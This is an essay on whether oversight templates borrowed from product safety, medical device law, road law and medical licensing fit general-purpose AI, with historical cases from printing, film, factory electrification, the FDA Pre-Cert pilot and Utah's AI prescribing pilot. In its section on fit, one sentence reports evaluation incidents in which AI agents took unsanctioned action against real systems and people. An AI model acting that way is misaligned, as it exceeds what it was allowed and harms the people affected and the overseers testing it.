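# Inherited institutional templates in AI oversight and whether they fit

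## What an institutional template is, and how much AI oversight has borrowed

An institutional template is a form of oversight that people in one field copy from another. It fixes who checks what, when, by what method and with what power to act on the result. Suppose a town that already inspects restaurant kitchens decides to regulate tattoo parlours. Its officials will probably send an inspector unannounced with a checklist, post a grade in the window and let her close the premises if conditions are bad enough. This should work, because an inspector can find an unsterilised needle during a visit much as she can find a dirty chopping board. The officials would learn far less from inspecting a private tutor this way, because the condition of the rooms doesn't show how good the teaching is.

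Governments and companies oversee artificial intelligence (AI) largely with templates of this kind, taken from product safety law, laboratory testing, drug approval, financial and security audits, nuclear hazard rules and bank supervision. The European Union's AI Act of 2024, for instance, builds on existing EU product safety law. Each template developed in response to a particular kind of thing and the dangers it posed, and it is an open question how closely AI and its dangers resemble those.

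The difficult case is the general-purpose AI model, which can do many different tasks and which companies can build into many products. The large language models behind chatbots are the best-known examples. For single-task software such as payroll, programmers write rules to meet a specification, and testers check the output against it. The developer of a general-purpose model instead trains it on huge quantities of text and other data, then finds out what it can do largely by trying it. The same model may then draft contracts, write software and answer medical questions, inside products made by companies the developer has never dealt with. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, point out that training sets a model's capabilities and that every system built on the model inherits them, although no single application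 makes them visible. The most capable general-purpose models at a given time are called frontier models, and most of them come from companies in the United States and China.

### Why institutions copy one another

*The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983, reprinted in 2000), by the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell, explains why organisations in the same line of work grow alike. It describes a paradox in which "rational actors make their organizations increasingly similar as they try to change them", and traces it to three kinds of pressure. Coercive pressure comes from bodies an organisation depends on, such as a government or a large customer. Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty, because managers who do not know what works, or cannot agree on their goals, imitate a similar organisation that seems to be doing well. Normative pressure comes from the professions, because people with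 the same training take the same idea of good practice from one employer to the next. All three can spread an organisational form whether or not it performs better than the alternatives. AI regulators face considerable technical uncertainty, so on this account they would imitate even where imitation served them poorly.

Lawyers have argued over the same habit under the name of legal transplants. In *Legal Transplants*, Alan Watson (1974) traced borrowed law from the ancient Near East to modern New Zealand and concluded that most law operates in a society very different from the one that first made it. In a later chapter, also called *Legal Transplants*, Watson argues that lawmakers borrow because "It saves them from thinking! And thinking is hard," even though borrowing may not serve society at large or even its ruling elite.

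Otto Kahn-Freund, by contrast, warned in *On Uses and Misuses of Comparative Law* (1974) that some legal rules are hard to move between countries. A carburettor moved from one car to another only has to be fitted properly, but a new body may reject a transplanted kidney. Kahn-Freund placed legal rules on a line between the two. International standards for a shipowner's liability are close to the carburettor. Rules are close to the kidney if they depend on who holds power in the country of origin, which includes both how parliament, ministers and courts divide decisions and how strong organised groups such as unions and employers are. In the eighteenth century, Montesquieu had stressed climate, religion and custom as obstacles to borrowing. Kahn-Freund thought that these obstacles had become much weaker among industrial countries and that political obstacles had become correspondingly stronger.

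Kahn-Freund's main example was Britain's Industrial Relations Act 1971, much of which followed American models. In the United States, a collective agreement between a union and an employer was generally a formal written document for a single plant, and a court could read it as a contract. In Britain, it was more often one stage in a continuous negotiation, and much of it rested on unwritten custom, so Kahn-Freund expected the American rules to fail there. He was more hopeful about the Act's protection against unfair dismissal, which went back to German law, because standards for individual workers are easier to transfer than rules about bargaining between organised groups. Parliament repealed the Act in 1974 under a newly elected government. The repeal fits his argument even if its causes were political rather than technical, because political resistance was the kind of rejection he had in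 mind.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Watson offers evidence that rules move and survive, but a rule can survive for centuries without working well. Kahn-Freund asked when a borrowed rule will work. In *Comparative Law as the Study of Transplants and Receptions* (2006), Michele Graziadei adds that a copied rule often changes after it arrives. France, Italy and the Netherlands all inherited the French civil code's provision on damage caused by things in a person's keeping, but only France developed it into a comprehensive system of strict liability (liability without proof of fault). Graziadei also observes that lawmakers seldom know thoroughly what they import. They find it reassuring that others have already tried a rule, and relying on a foreign model can amount to admitting that they lack expertise of their own.

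The legal transplants in this literature mostly move from one country to another. AI oversight often borrows templates from other subjects within the same country, so the courts and ministries stay the same but the thing they regulate is new. Kahn-Freund's concern with power still applies, since somebody must be able to make a developer comply. But the nature of the thing being regulated, to which he gave little attention, now matters a great deal.

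People often choose a template by analogy. In *AI is Like…*, Matthijs Maas (2023) found that analogies influence technology policy at five stages: what engineers invent, which effects scholars study, which problems reach the political agenda, how policymakers frame those problems, and how legislatures and courts respond. The review lists 55 analogies for AI, including a brain, an alien, a weapon and the new electricity. If officials think of AI as a product, they naturally turn to procurement and product safety rules. They may then miss risks that arise during a model's development, or effects on fundamental rights that do not look like consumer harm.

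In a 2011 study that Maas cites, participants who read about crime as a "beast" were more inclined to recommend law-and-order measures than those who read about it as a "virus", but a majority in both groups recommended them. This kind of analogy influences opinion but does not determine it. The danger is greater when a poor description is written into law, as with American export controls of the 1990s, whose thresholds for "high-performance computers" treated a fast-moving technology as static. Maas does not argue against analogies, and holds that they cannot be wrong, only more or less tenuous and more or less suitable for a given purpose. Maas advises asking which features of AI a comparison emphasizes, which it hides, and what follows for regulation.

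### Five questions about fit

The same kind of scrutiny can apply to institutions. Five fit questions cover most of what a template takes for granted:

- Object: is the regulated thing bounded, and does it stay as it was when the examiner saw it?
- Purpose: does the examiner know, at the time of the check, what people will use it for?
- Measurement: does the test predict harm in use?
- Timing: does the check come before harm can occur?
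- Examiner: is there someone independent with the skill, the access and the power to act?

An electric kettle passes all five. It has a body, a lid, a heating element and a cord, and the one in the shop is practically identical to the one on the test bench. It will not gain new functions after the sale. Its purpose is to boil water, and the maker can also foresee occasional other uses, such as heating soup. A technician can let it boil dry to check that it switches off, pull at the cord and measure the insulation. These tests predict burns, shocks and fires because they reproduce what happens to kettles in kitchens. The technician can run them before the first sale, and testing a prototype endangers hardly anyone. Finally, a public authority can buy a kettle like any other customer, have an independent laboratory test it and order the model off the market if it fails.

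None of the answers is as clear for a general-purpose AI model. Timing is one example, because danger can arise during an evaluation, which is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. Schwab and colleagues report that in July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, disclosed nineteen events across ten evaluation runs in which AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real systems and people. Two frontier developers published similar accounts that month.

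### Twenty jurisdictions and their regulators

The mapping by Schwab and colleagues, published as a working paper in August 2026, shows how much AI oversight relies on older institutions. It covers twenty jurisdictions that the researchers call AI middle-powers, which host no frontier developer but matter as markets or rule-makers. They include the European Union, the United Kingdom, Brazil, India, Japan and Kenya. The study excludes the United States and China.

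Between 8 June and 30 July 2026 the team searched official gazettes, statute databases and the publications of ministries and regulators for provisions on general-purpose AI. The search covered four areas: systemic risk assessment; evaluation and verification; prohibitions and breach detection; and serious incident reporting. The team found 382 provisions in 101 instruments, which include laws, guidance, strategies and bills. When a completed search found nothing in an area, they recorded that as a result. An AI model helped extract most of the records, and a researcher checked each of these against the original text. Outside experts reviewed the findings for every jurisdiction.

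The instruments name 144 governance actors, or bodies with some role in overseeing AI. Governments created only 31 specifically for AI. The other 113, close to four in five, had mandates that predate general-purpose AI. Of these, 84 have since acquired a formal AI mandate, and 29 oversee AI through their existing functions without a formal mandate for it. Ministries and departments are the largest group, at 53, followed by 33 sector regulators. Nine of the 144 are dedicated AI regulators, and five of them have no enforcement powers.

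Most of the provisions are also weak in law. Only 85 of the 382, or 22 percent, are legally binding, and 44 of those 85 come from the European Union and Brazil. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no binding provision of their own. We can infer little about borrowing from this figure, but it matters to the examiner question because a body that can only recommend may be unable to make a developer change anything. The figure probably understates the pressure that some companies feel. A Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that firms there understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey", and the team coded only what documents require, not what officials and companies do. The team also chose the twenty jurisdictions by judgment rather than at random, and left out defence and national security, so its proportions do not describe the world as a whole.

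Under the heading "Governance built on borrowed institutions", Schwab and colleagues suggest that reliance on older bodies goes together with two other patterns. First, duties tend to fall on parties those bodies already supervised, such as banks, online platforms and government suppliers, and seldom on the company that built the model. Second, the bodies that can test models mostly lack the authority to act on the results. Eleven jurisdictions have a body for evaluating AI, but only the European Union's AI Office has powers to follow up what it finds. The researchers offer the connection as a hypothesis for later comparative work or fieldwork. They warn against reading it as a failed attempt to regulate models, since these governments may have chosen to regulate the uses of AI rather than developers abroad, who are mostly beyond their reach.

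Borrowing alone is therefore not evidence of misfit. A financial supervisor that issues guidance on AI already has power over the firms that receive it, a working channel for reports and a mandate to prevent the harm in question. Four documents from financial authorities contain 15 of the 55 provisions that Schwab and colleagues class as enforceable soft law, meaning recommendations from a body with enforcement powers. Some mature financial regimes also require firms to group incidents and look for a common cause, which none of the AI instruments in the sample does.

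The weak point of a borrowed reporting channel is its trigger, the event that obliges someone to report. When the duty comes from data protection, payment services or anti-money-laundering rules, a serious AI failure may go unreported if it leaks no personal data, interrupts no service and produces no suspicious transaction. Korea has a general AI statute, but the statute has no channel for reporting serious incidents, so the only reports run through the older system for financial firms. Governments can widen a trigger without building a new channel. Israel's authority on money laundering and terrorist financing has told reporting bodies to file when suspicion arises from the use of generative AI or deepfakes, and India has added AI-assisted exploitation to the events that organisations must report to its computer emergency team within six hours.

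## How printed books, film and electric factories moved away from earlier formats

A government that extends an old reporting duty to cover AI is adapting a format designed for another purpose. People who work with new technologies have often done the same. Early printers made books that looked like manuscripts, and the first owners of electric factories kept the shafts and belts of steam power. Printers and factory owners eventually abandoned their inherited formats, which might suggest that governments will also replace the formats they have borrowed for AI.

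Two well-known theories treat this kind of borrowing as normal. The Canadian media theorist Marshall McLuhan argued in *Understanding Media* (1964) that the content of any medium is another medium. In a passage that Kuhns reproduces in *A dictionary of Marshall McLuhan's quotations*, McLuhan gives speech as the content of books and the novel as the content of films. He added that people who try to restrain a medium always aim at its content, although radio, for example, has effects that do not depend on its programmes.

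In *Remediation*, Bolter and Grusin (1999) use the title word to mean the refashioning of one medium in another. They argue that photographers refashioned painting, film-makers refashioned photography and the stage, and television producers refashioned film, vaudeville and radio. They reject the assumption that a new medium must break with older ones to matter. Older media can also borrow from newer ones. The University of Basel's *Surface Reading & the Materiality of Communication* cites their example of the Disney cartoons of the 1990s, whose makers absorbed computer graphics into traditional film. Neither theory treats a borrowed format as a sign of failure, but neither explains when it will start to hold people back.

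### Books

The first printers imitated manuscripts as closely as they could, according to *Title Pages, A Footnote to the History of Printing* in the University of Rochester Library Bulletin. Manuscripts had no title pages, but a scribe might close the text with a colophon, a short statement of what the work was and sometimes who had made it. Page numbers were also rare. The University of Cambridge's *Foliation and pagination* explains that scribes' handwriting differed, so a given passage fell in a different place in each copy. Page numbers therefore helped only readers of the same copy, and scholars generally cited a text by its parts or chapters, if it had them.

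Printing began in Europe in the 1450s and made it possible to number every copy of an edition identically, but printers took more than a century to make full use of this. In the fifteenth century they experimented with numbering the leaves, at first by hand. They began to number pages at the start of the sixteenth century, and the practice was standard by the end of the century. Indexes and tables of contents already existed, but became more accurate and detailed once they could refer to numbered pages.

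The title page had more to do with trade. A manuscript's owner knew what it was, but a printer had to sell many copies to people who did not, according to a report from NTG, a Dutch-language group for users of typesetting software. The University of Michigan Library's *Experiments & Standards* adds that buyers usually commissioned their own bindings, so printers had to store unbound books and tell them apart. Margaret Smith's history of the early title page traces it from a blank leaf to a short printed label and then to a label with a woodcut. The first examples date from the late fifteenth century, about two generations after Gutenberg, and the title page was standard by the early sixteenth. The change was not steady, and Erhard Ratdolt, who printed one of the first title pages, later went back to printing books without them.

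### Film

The film historian Tom Gunning argued in a 1986 essay, which Strauven reprints with replies in *The Cinema of Attractions Reloaded* (2006), that film-makers until about 1906 or 1907 mostly used film to show things rather than to tell stories. He called this the "cinema of attractions". Their films showed oncoming trains, conjuring tricks and comedians who smirked at the camera. Georges Méliès, the French director of trick films, said he considered the story only at the end, as a pretext for his effects. Audiences mainly saw these films in vaudeville theatres, among singers, acrobats and other unrelated acts. The format that film-makers first inherited was therefore the variety show, whereas the familiar account says they began by photographing plays and then discovered editing and the close-up. McLuhan's remark about the novel also fits these years badly.

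Early films also used close-ups. In *The Gay Shoe Clerk* (1903), the American director Edwin Porter cut to a close-up of a customer's ankle as she lifted her hem. Gunning argues that the enlargement was the attraction itself, whereas later directors used close-ups to punctuate a story. The device stayed much the same, but its function changed. Gunning and his collaborator André Gaudreault take this idea of change from the Russian critic Yury Tynianov, who thought that literature evolves when existing elements acquire new functions.

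Producers began to model films on serious theatre in about 1907, when they started filming famous actors in famous plays. Modern editing developed in the same years. *The Films*, a history of American film from 1907 to 1915, describes how directors learned to cut back and forth between two actions happening at once, a technique then called "alternate scenes". Many of the directors who changed film style had come from the theatre, while veteran filmmakers such as Porter were more likely to keep the earlier styles.

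Several pressures pushed film-makers towards clearer storytelling. The audience had grown and came from many cultures, so film-makers could no longer assume that viewers would recognise a well-known tale. Some theatres employed a lecturer to explain the plot, but a film that needed no explanation could play anywhere. Reformers wanted films with a moral lesson. Producers also wanted a standard product, and many films at the Biograph company came to measure between 990 and 998 feet.

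*Early Cinema* suggests that film might have stayed free of borrowed conventions for longer if it had made less money. *Scene Dissection, Spectacle, Film as Art* explains that when films became longer and more expensive, the classics gave producers proven material. This resembles the imitation under uncertainty that DiMaggio and Powell described, and it happened in an established industry with more to lose.

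Charles Musser, another historian in Strauven's collection, thinks that Gunning's account applies to many short films made before the rise of the story film but not to the whole period before 1906. He points out that exhibitors sometimes joined short films into a longer narrative. He also found from the Edison company's sales records that story films were what drew people to nickelodeons, the cheap early cinemas, in 1904–1906. The two historians disagree about when stories became important, but neither supports the simple sequence of filmed plays followed by real cinema.

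That sequence partly reflects hindsight. Porter's *Life of an American Fireman* (1903) originally showed the same rescue twice, first from inside the house and then from outside. Someone later recut the film to alternate between the two views, either to modernise it or because the original order looked like a mistake. Researchers have since established that the recut version is not the original. Gaudreault and Gunning accuse earlier historians of a similar error in judging the first films by norms that did not yet exist.

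### Factories

Before electricity, most factories took all their power from one steam engine or water wheel. In *From Shafts to Wires*, Devine (1983) describes how the engine or wheel turned iron or steel line shafts, usually three inches thick, which hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion to shorter countershafts, and more belts carried it down to the machines. To start a machine, the operator worked a clutch or shifted a belt from an idle pulley to a driving one.

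Under this arrangement, machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The whole network turned from morning until night, even when few machines were working, and a broken shaft could stop a room or the entire factory. By various estimates, turning the shafts alone took between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power.

Manufacturers probably first drove machinery with electricity in 1883. At first, they replaced the engine and kept everything else. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, the new motors stood in the basement near the old steam engines, and one of them drove 1,200 looms through belts and shafts. This was sensible because the mill could draw power from a dam upriver, the shafts were already in place, and manufacturers knew the problems with shafts. Devine notes that people in the 1880s and 1890s did not see this as forcing a new technology into an old framework.

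During the 1890s some owners divided their machines into groups and gave each group its own motor and a short shaft. With this "group drive" they could switch off a department that had no work, and they typically used 20 to 25 percent less coal. They could also arrange buildings more freely and often paid less for fire insurance, since belts no longer had to pass through holes in the floors. But fuel was usually only about 0.5 to 3 percent of production costs, so even a large energy saving did little directly to lower them.

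The bigger change was "unit drive", which gave each machine its own motor. Most engineers in the 1890s advised against it for all but the largest machines, with good reason. Machines in a group rarely all need full power at once, so a shared motor only has to meet their average load plus a safety margin, while a separate motor has to meet its machine's maximum load. Unit drive therefore often required five to seven times as much motor capacity for the same machines and usually cost somewhat more to install.

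The main benefits lay elsewhere. With no shafts overhead, managers could place machines in the order of the work and run cranes anywhere in the building. They could let in more light and expand without rehanging the shafting. The US Government Printing Office fitted in forty more presses without enlarging its floor. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, reported that output often rose by 20 or 30 percent with the same space, machinery and workforce. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said that he would have chosen electric drive even if it had needed several times the power. These were enthusiasts talking to other engineers, but Devine's figures for American manufacturing as a whole later moved the same way:

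| Year | Electric share of capacity for driving machinery | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | about 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Between 1909 and 1919 the electric share more than doubled, yet output per hour rose only 12 percent and output per unit of capital fell. In the next decade the electric share grew by slightly fewer percentage points, but output per hour rose 72 percent. The electric share includes motors that turned old shafts, so it doesn't measure how far manufacturers redesigned their factories. Nobody collected comprehensive figures on unit drive, but Devine infers from engineering debates, machine design and the electricity supply that it became the main form of electric drive only after the First World War.

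David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, use a broader measure, output relative to capital and labour together. In manufacturing, this measure grew by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 percent a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which suggests that the cause was general rather than specific to a few industries.

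David and Wright attribute the slow start largely to old plants that still worked and were unprofitable to replace. Manufacturers also needed cheap electricity and machine tools designed for motors. In 1909 they generated the electricity for 64 percent of their motor capacity on site, but by 1919 utilities supplied 57 percent. Firms building new plants adopted utility power and unit drive more readily than firms that would have had to write off existing equipment. As late as 1926, a General Electric engineer thought the choice between group and unit drive depended on operating conditions, and a shoe factory in Maine used electric motors to turn its line shafts until 1962.

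The economist Paul David made the episode famous in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). As the newsletter Faster, Please! recounts in *The Dynamo, the Computer and ChatGPT*, David used it to explain the Solow paradox, the puzzle that computers were spreading without an obvious gain in productivity. But new factory layouts do not explain all of the productivity surge of the 1920s. War and then legislation ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 industrial wages were 50 to 70 percent higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Employers hired more carefully and kept workers longer. David and Wright therefore consider a purely technological explanation inadequate.

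### From technologies to institutions

An agency that adds an AI test to an existing approval procedure looks rather like the mill owner who put a motor in the basement. If the comparison holds, the agency will gain little until it redesigns the whole procedure.

One objection is that people remember these cases because the formats changed, while inherited formats that lasted get less attention. Makers of manuscripts, for example, put marks known as signatures on each gathering, or group of folded leaves, to keep the gatherings in order. Printers went on using them because binders still had to put folded sheets in the right sequence, and Japan's National Diet Library describes how signatures guided the binders of fifteenth-century printed books. Manufacturers likewise kept shafts and belts when they moved from water power to steam before 1870, and Devine finds that this move brought no change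 in factory design comparable to the one that came with electricity. The three histories would look the same even if nine in ten inherited formats had lasted, so we cannot use them to estimate how likely a borrowed form of AI oversight is to fail.

Laws also change differently from products. A printer could try a title page on one edition and leave it off the next. A manufacturer could build one new factory, compare its output with that of an old one, and keep the profit if the new layout was better. Competitors then had a reason to copy it. A law usually binds every firm in a jurisdiction at once, so there is no rival arrangement there to compare it with. Its benefits are also harder to count, because they are largely accidents that did not happen. Officials and firms that have learned to work with a law may defend it even if it does little good. Even the quick repeal of Britain's Industrial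 Relations Act followed an election rather than a trial of two systems. Motor car law is a closer comparison for AI oversight in this respect, because legislators had to change it.

We also should not use these cases to predict how long a change of format will take. Title pages became standard within a few decades of their first appearance, while electric motors took more than forty years to dominate American factories. David's *Computer and Dynamo* stresses that a shift from one technological regime to another depends on particular circumstances and on the steps that came before. For instance, utilities could supply cheap electricity partly because political changes had freed them from regulation by town governments.

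The cases do support the more limited expectation that a new method may show little benefit while the arrangements around it stay the same. A disappointing trial inside an old procedure is therefore weak evidence against the method. It is not evidence for a complete redesign either, because the benefits of a redesign have to come from specific changes. In factories, they came from the order of the machines, the use of cranes and better light.

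Each of these formats made sense under particular conditions. Page numbers were of little use to scholars while the same passage fell on a different page in every handwritten copy. Long shafts made sense while a factory had one large engine, and signatures lasted because binders still had folded sheets to put in order. Drug trials and bank inspections also depend on certain conditions, and whether those conditions hold for general-purpose AI models depends on the models and the companies that build them.

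## How road law changed for the motor car, and device law for software

Road law and medical device law both began with rules for one kind of machine and later had to cover another. In Britain, rules for steam engines applied to the first motor cars. In the United States, rules for devices such as pacemakers now apply to software that its makers can rewrite after sale.

### From traction engines to motor cars

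Traction engines were steam locomotives that ran on roads. They pulled heavy loads and farm machinery, and could weigh ten tons or more. The UK Parliament's *Locomotive Act 1861* limited them to 10 mph on the open road and 5 mph in a city, town or village. Parliament cut both limits four years later. Grace's Guide's *1865 Locomotive Act* lists the new limits as 4 mph in the country and 2 mph in towns, and describes a crew of a driver, a stoker and a man who walked 60 yards ahead with a red flag.

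These rules suited a traction engine fairly well, though they look absurd when applied to a car. Roads were full of horses, and a hissing engine could make them bolt, so the man in front had to warn riders and drivers, signal the engine to stop when necessary and help horses to pass. The owner of a slow, heavy engine also lost much less by keeping to walking pace than a motorist would have. The exact speed limits are harder to justify, since Parliament had thought ten miles an hour acceptable only four years before it set them. Other rules dealt with other hazards. The trade magazine Commercial Motor later explained that the 1861 Act limited the weight on each pair of wheels, and that an Act of 1878 required engines to consume their own smoke.

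*Regulating Complex and Uncertain AI Technologies* (2025), an opinion article from the American think tank AEI, uses the red flag law as a warning against hasty AI rules. It argues that the law kept people from travelling faster, which is true of cars. It also argues that the law guarded against loss of control, which was more likely with a horse than with an engine. This overlooks the other horses on the road, which the man with the flag was there to protect. The article adds that more people came to harm after repeal because they had had no chance to learn how fast the new machines could go, but it gives no casualty figures.

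The legal term "locomotive" was too broad. It covered anything on the road that moved by steam or any other non-animal power, so a small petrol car of the 1890s counted as one. The 1878 Act had loosened the law a little by reducing the walker's distance to 20 yards and letting local authorities decide whether he had to carry a flag. It did not specify the flag's size. Worcester People and Places' *Early Restrictions on Mechanical Vehicles* (2023) describes how Henry Hewetson, the English agent for Benz, infuriated the police by sending his young son ahead with an inch of red ribbon tied to a pencil, which may have met the letter of the rule but can hardly have warned anyone.

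The UK Parliament relaxed its rules in 1896, under pressure from people who wanted a British motor industry to match those of France and Germany. The *Locomotives on Highways Act 1896* exempted a vehicle from the older rules if it weighed under three tons unladen, drew no more than one other vehicle and was built to emit no visible smoke or vapour in normal use. These conditions reflected the hazards of the traction engine, such as damage to roads and frightened horses, which a light car was less likely to cause. The law now treated exempt vehicles as carriages, a category that was also inherited but fitted them better, and limited them to 14 mph.

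The older rules remained in force for heavy engines. In 1916, Commercial Motor's *The Law of Locomotives* still listed the lamps that the 1865 Act required and the £10 penalty for going without them. This supports the view that the main mistake was applying the Act to cars, rather than having it at all.

The carriage soon stopped being a good model too, because a driver could injure someone and be miles away before anyone learned who it was. The Motor Car Act 1903 required owners to register their cars and display a number. Drivers had to hold a licence, but anyone old enough could buy one without showing that they could drive. The Act also raised the speed limit to 20 mph. Parliament meant it to lapse after three years, but kept renewing it until the Road Traffic Act 1930 replaced it. The 1930 Act made drivers insure against injury to other people, and an Act in 1934 introduced the driving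 test.

| | Under the 1865 Act | Under later law |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | One class for every road locomotive | Registration from 1904, roadworthiness tests from 1960 |
| Driver | A crew of at least three, with no test of skill | Licences from 1904, compulsory tests for new drivers from 1935 |
| Road | 4 mph in the country, 2 mph in towns | A 30 mph limit in built-up areas from 1935 |
| Liability | Fines for breaking the rules | Compulsory insurance from 1931 |

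The 1865 Act regulated the engine, its crew and its speed in a single rule. Later law let each part change without affecting the others. A licensed driver can change cars without taking a new test, and a council can slow traffic outside a school without altering the cars. Insurance covers the accidents that still happen, so a victim can be compensated even if the driver has no money. Parliament added these parts over several decades, without designing them as a whole. People had been driving cars in Britain for more than thirty years before it required insurance or a test.

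This division depends on a clear line between the machine and the person controlling it. A car has no judgement, so an inspector can examine the brakes and leave the driver's judgement to the driving examiner. An AI system that makes decisions for its user is partly the vehicle and partly the driver, so it is harder to say whether the inspector or the driving examiner should assess it.

### Certifying the company

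American medicine relies on a similar division. The federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates devices, while the states license the doctors and nurses who use them.

In 1976 Congress set up a system that sorts medical devices into three classes, from simple products that need only general rules to risky ones that need approval before sale. For most devices that need a review, the maker submits a particular design and usually has to submit again if it changes that design significantly. This works well enough for a pacemaker, whose hardware can't be altered once it is implanted. A software company can correct a fault overnight, but if the correction significantly changes the product, the company may have to wait for a reviewer before releasing it.

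In July 2017 the FDA began a precertification pilot called Pre-Cert to test whether it could examine the company instead of each product. *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report* (Al-Faruque, 2022) describes the idea as approval based on how much regulators trust the manufacturer. A company that showed good engineering habits and a record of monitoring its products would face a shorter review of each new product, or perhaps none. The approach somewhat resembles bank supervision, in which examiners judge the whole firm.

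The FDA's final report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), explains how the agency tried this out. Officials visited companies or met them remotely for "excellence appraisals", and talked to software engineers, security staff, clinical specialists and customer service teams. They collected 250 performance indicators and measures and sorted them into nine categories, such as complaints, defects, security and rollbacks (returns to an earlier version after a bad update). They then created mock applications that combined an appraisal with a shortened product review, to see whether these gave enough information for a decision. The real applications went through the ordinary process, so the pilot didn't change any decision about what could go on sale.

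Officials learned a good deal from the appraisals about how software companies work. They learned more from measures of whether a process was effective than from the written procedures. But they had not fixed the criteria in advance, and the results were too vague to support regulatory decisions. Product reviewers could use either a bare statement that a company had passed or a full report they could study. A short summary was the worst option because it raised more questions than it answered.

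The law also constrained the pilot, which had only nine participants because US federal agencies need special approval before collecting identical information from ten or more. The FDA could not make even those nine provide information that existing law did not already require. It had also limited the pilot to De Novo classification, a route for new kinds of low- or moderate-risk device with no equivalent on the market. According to Citeline's *Digital Health Precertification*, an opinion piece, the agency did this after three senators complained in 2018 that it was exceeding its powers.

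De Novo turned out to be a poor pathway for the experiment. Companies put forward few suitable devices. A De Novo decision also sets the conditions for any later substantially equivalent device, whoever makes it. If the FDA had given a light review to a device from a company it had visited and trusted, a competitor it had never visited could have brought out a similar product under the same conditions. The agency could not try the method on a broad sample of devices or confine its effects to the companies it had appraised, and concluded that the approach was impractical without new legislation.

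The pilot could not become a programme because the FDA lacked the authority, but that was not the only difficulty. The FDA also found that an appraisal could not replace product-specific reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices. A careful company can still make a product that misreads scans, and finding this out requires checking the product. The agency was not yet ready to identify even the low-risk devices for which an appraisal alone would be enough. FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Pre-Cert Pilot Ends. Will there be a Sequel?* adds that the agency asked for a new law but gave no detail about what it should contain.

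### Approving updates in advance

Congress gave the FDA a narrower power in December 2022, three months after the report. The agency may now approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. In the plan, the maker describes the changes it expects to make and how it will test each one, and assesses their benefits and risks. The maker can then release any update that stays within the plan without another submission. The FDA still reviews the product, but it approves a range of future versions together with the first.

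A hypothetical program looks for bleeding in brain scans. The maker expects to retrain it each year on new scans and says so in the plan. The plan requires a test on 500 scans that the developers have never used in training, 200 with a bleed and 300 without. A new version must find at least 90 percent of the bleeds and clear at least 88 percent of the other scans.

The first retrained version finds 188 of the 200 bleeds (94 percent) and clears 270 of the 300 other scans (90 percent). The maker may release it, provided it follows the plan's other steps, such as telling hospitals what has changed. The next version finds 194 bleeds (97 percent) but clears only 252 of the other scans (84 percent). It misses fewer bleeds but raises 48 false alarms instead of 30, so the maker may not release it under the plan. To make the program detect tumours as well, the maker would need a new submission whatever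 the test results, because the plan covers only bleeding.

The plan relaxes the 1976 system's assumption that a device's design stays fixed, but keeps the assumption that the device has a stated purpose. It can work because the maker and the FDA know what the program will be for, so they can agree on a test years ahead. This would be much harder with an assistant built on a general-purpose AI model, which a hospital might use both to summarise records and to suggest drug doses. If the company behind the model replaced it with a new version, the assistant might gain or lose abilities that nobody had listed in the plan.

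Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, argues that device law suits software with a narrow use, such as reading one kind of scan, because reviewers can measure its performance on a finite set of tasks. A generative AI model, which produces text or other content, can interpret laboratory results, work out doses and advise patients. To Bressman, this "sounds less like a medical device and more like a human practitioner". As of April 2026, the FDA had not authorised any generative AI model as a device. Bressman attributes this partly to legal exemptions for some software that supports clinical decisions, and partly to companies' efforts to keep their products outside the definition of a device. Doctors and patients were still using generative AI, but the FDA had not reviewed what they used.

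### Utah's acne prescriptions

Utah has instead approached the matter through its power over the practice of medicine. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, can agree with a licensing agency to relax a state rule for one company for a limited time. Doctronic, which runs the first such prescribing pilot, uses AI to renew prescriptions that a doctor has already written. According to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), state and federal law do not technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene.

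On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot that goes further, because its AI issues new prescriptions. According to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, patients pay $4.99 for a subscription, answer questions about their health and upload photographs of their face in different lighting. The system analyses the photographs and recommends a treatment, and patients check in every week. If the treatment isn't working, the case goes to a human clinician.

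The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that the AI may prescribe only low-risk treatments applied to the skin. The AI must turn away or refer anyone who is under 18, is pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne.

Physicians check the AI's work in three stages. For the first 100 patients, they review every prescription before it goes to a pharmacy, and the state says two independent physicians review each one. In the second stage, they review prescriptions after the AI has issued them. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that this stage lasts until the 500th patient, while Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that it would cover roughly the next 500. After that, physicians review samples. Bruce reports that they do this weekly, but the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy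 describes a monthly audit of at least 10 percent of prescriptions, plus a review of every reported injury or disagreement.

The company can move on after the hundredth patient only if the AI has agreed with the physicians at least 95 percent of the time and has never missed a condition that should have made it stop. After a serious injury or system failure, every prescription goes back to human review.

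The stages closely resemble a young doctor's training. In an American residency, the years of supervised hospital work after medical school, a senior doctor first watches the resident directly, later is only on call, and eventually reviews some cases after the patient has gone home. In both systems, independence depends on performance and comes first for easier work.

A resident, however, has already spent years studying medicine and passed general examinations, whereas Nolla's system needs approval for only one mild condition. Residents also learn from their supervisors' corrections, while the Utah stages mainly measure whether the AI is good enough. A new version of the software might not behave like the one that was evaluated. A fault in the software can affect everyone who uses it, whereas a resident's bad habit harms only that resident's patients.

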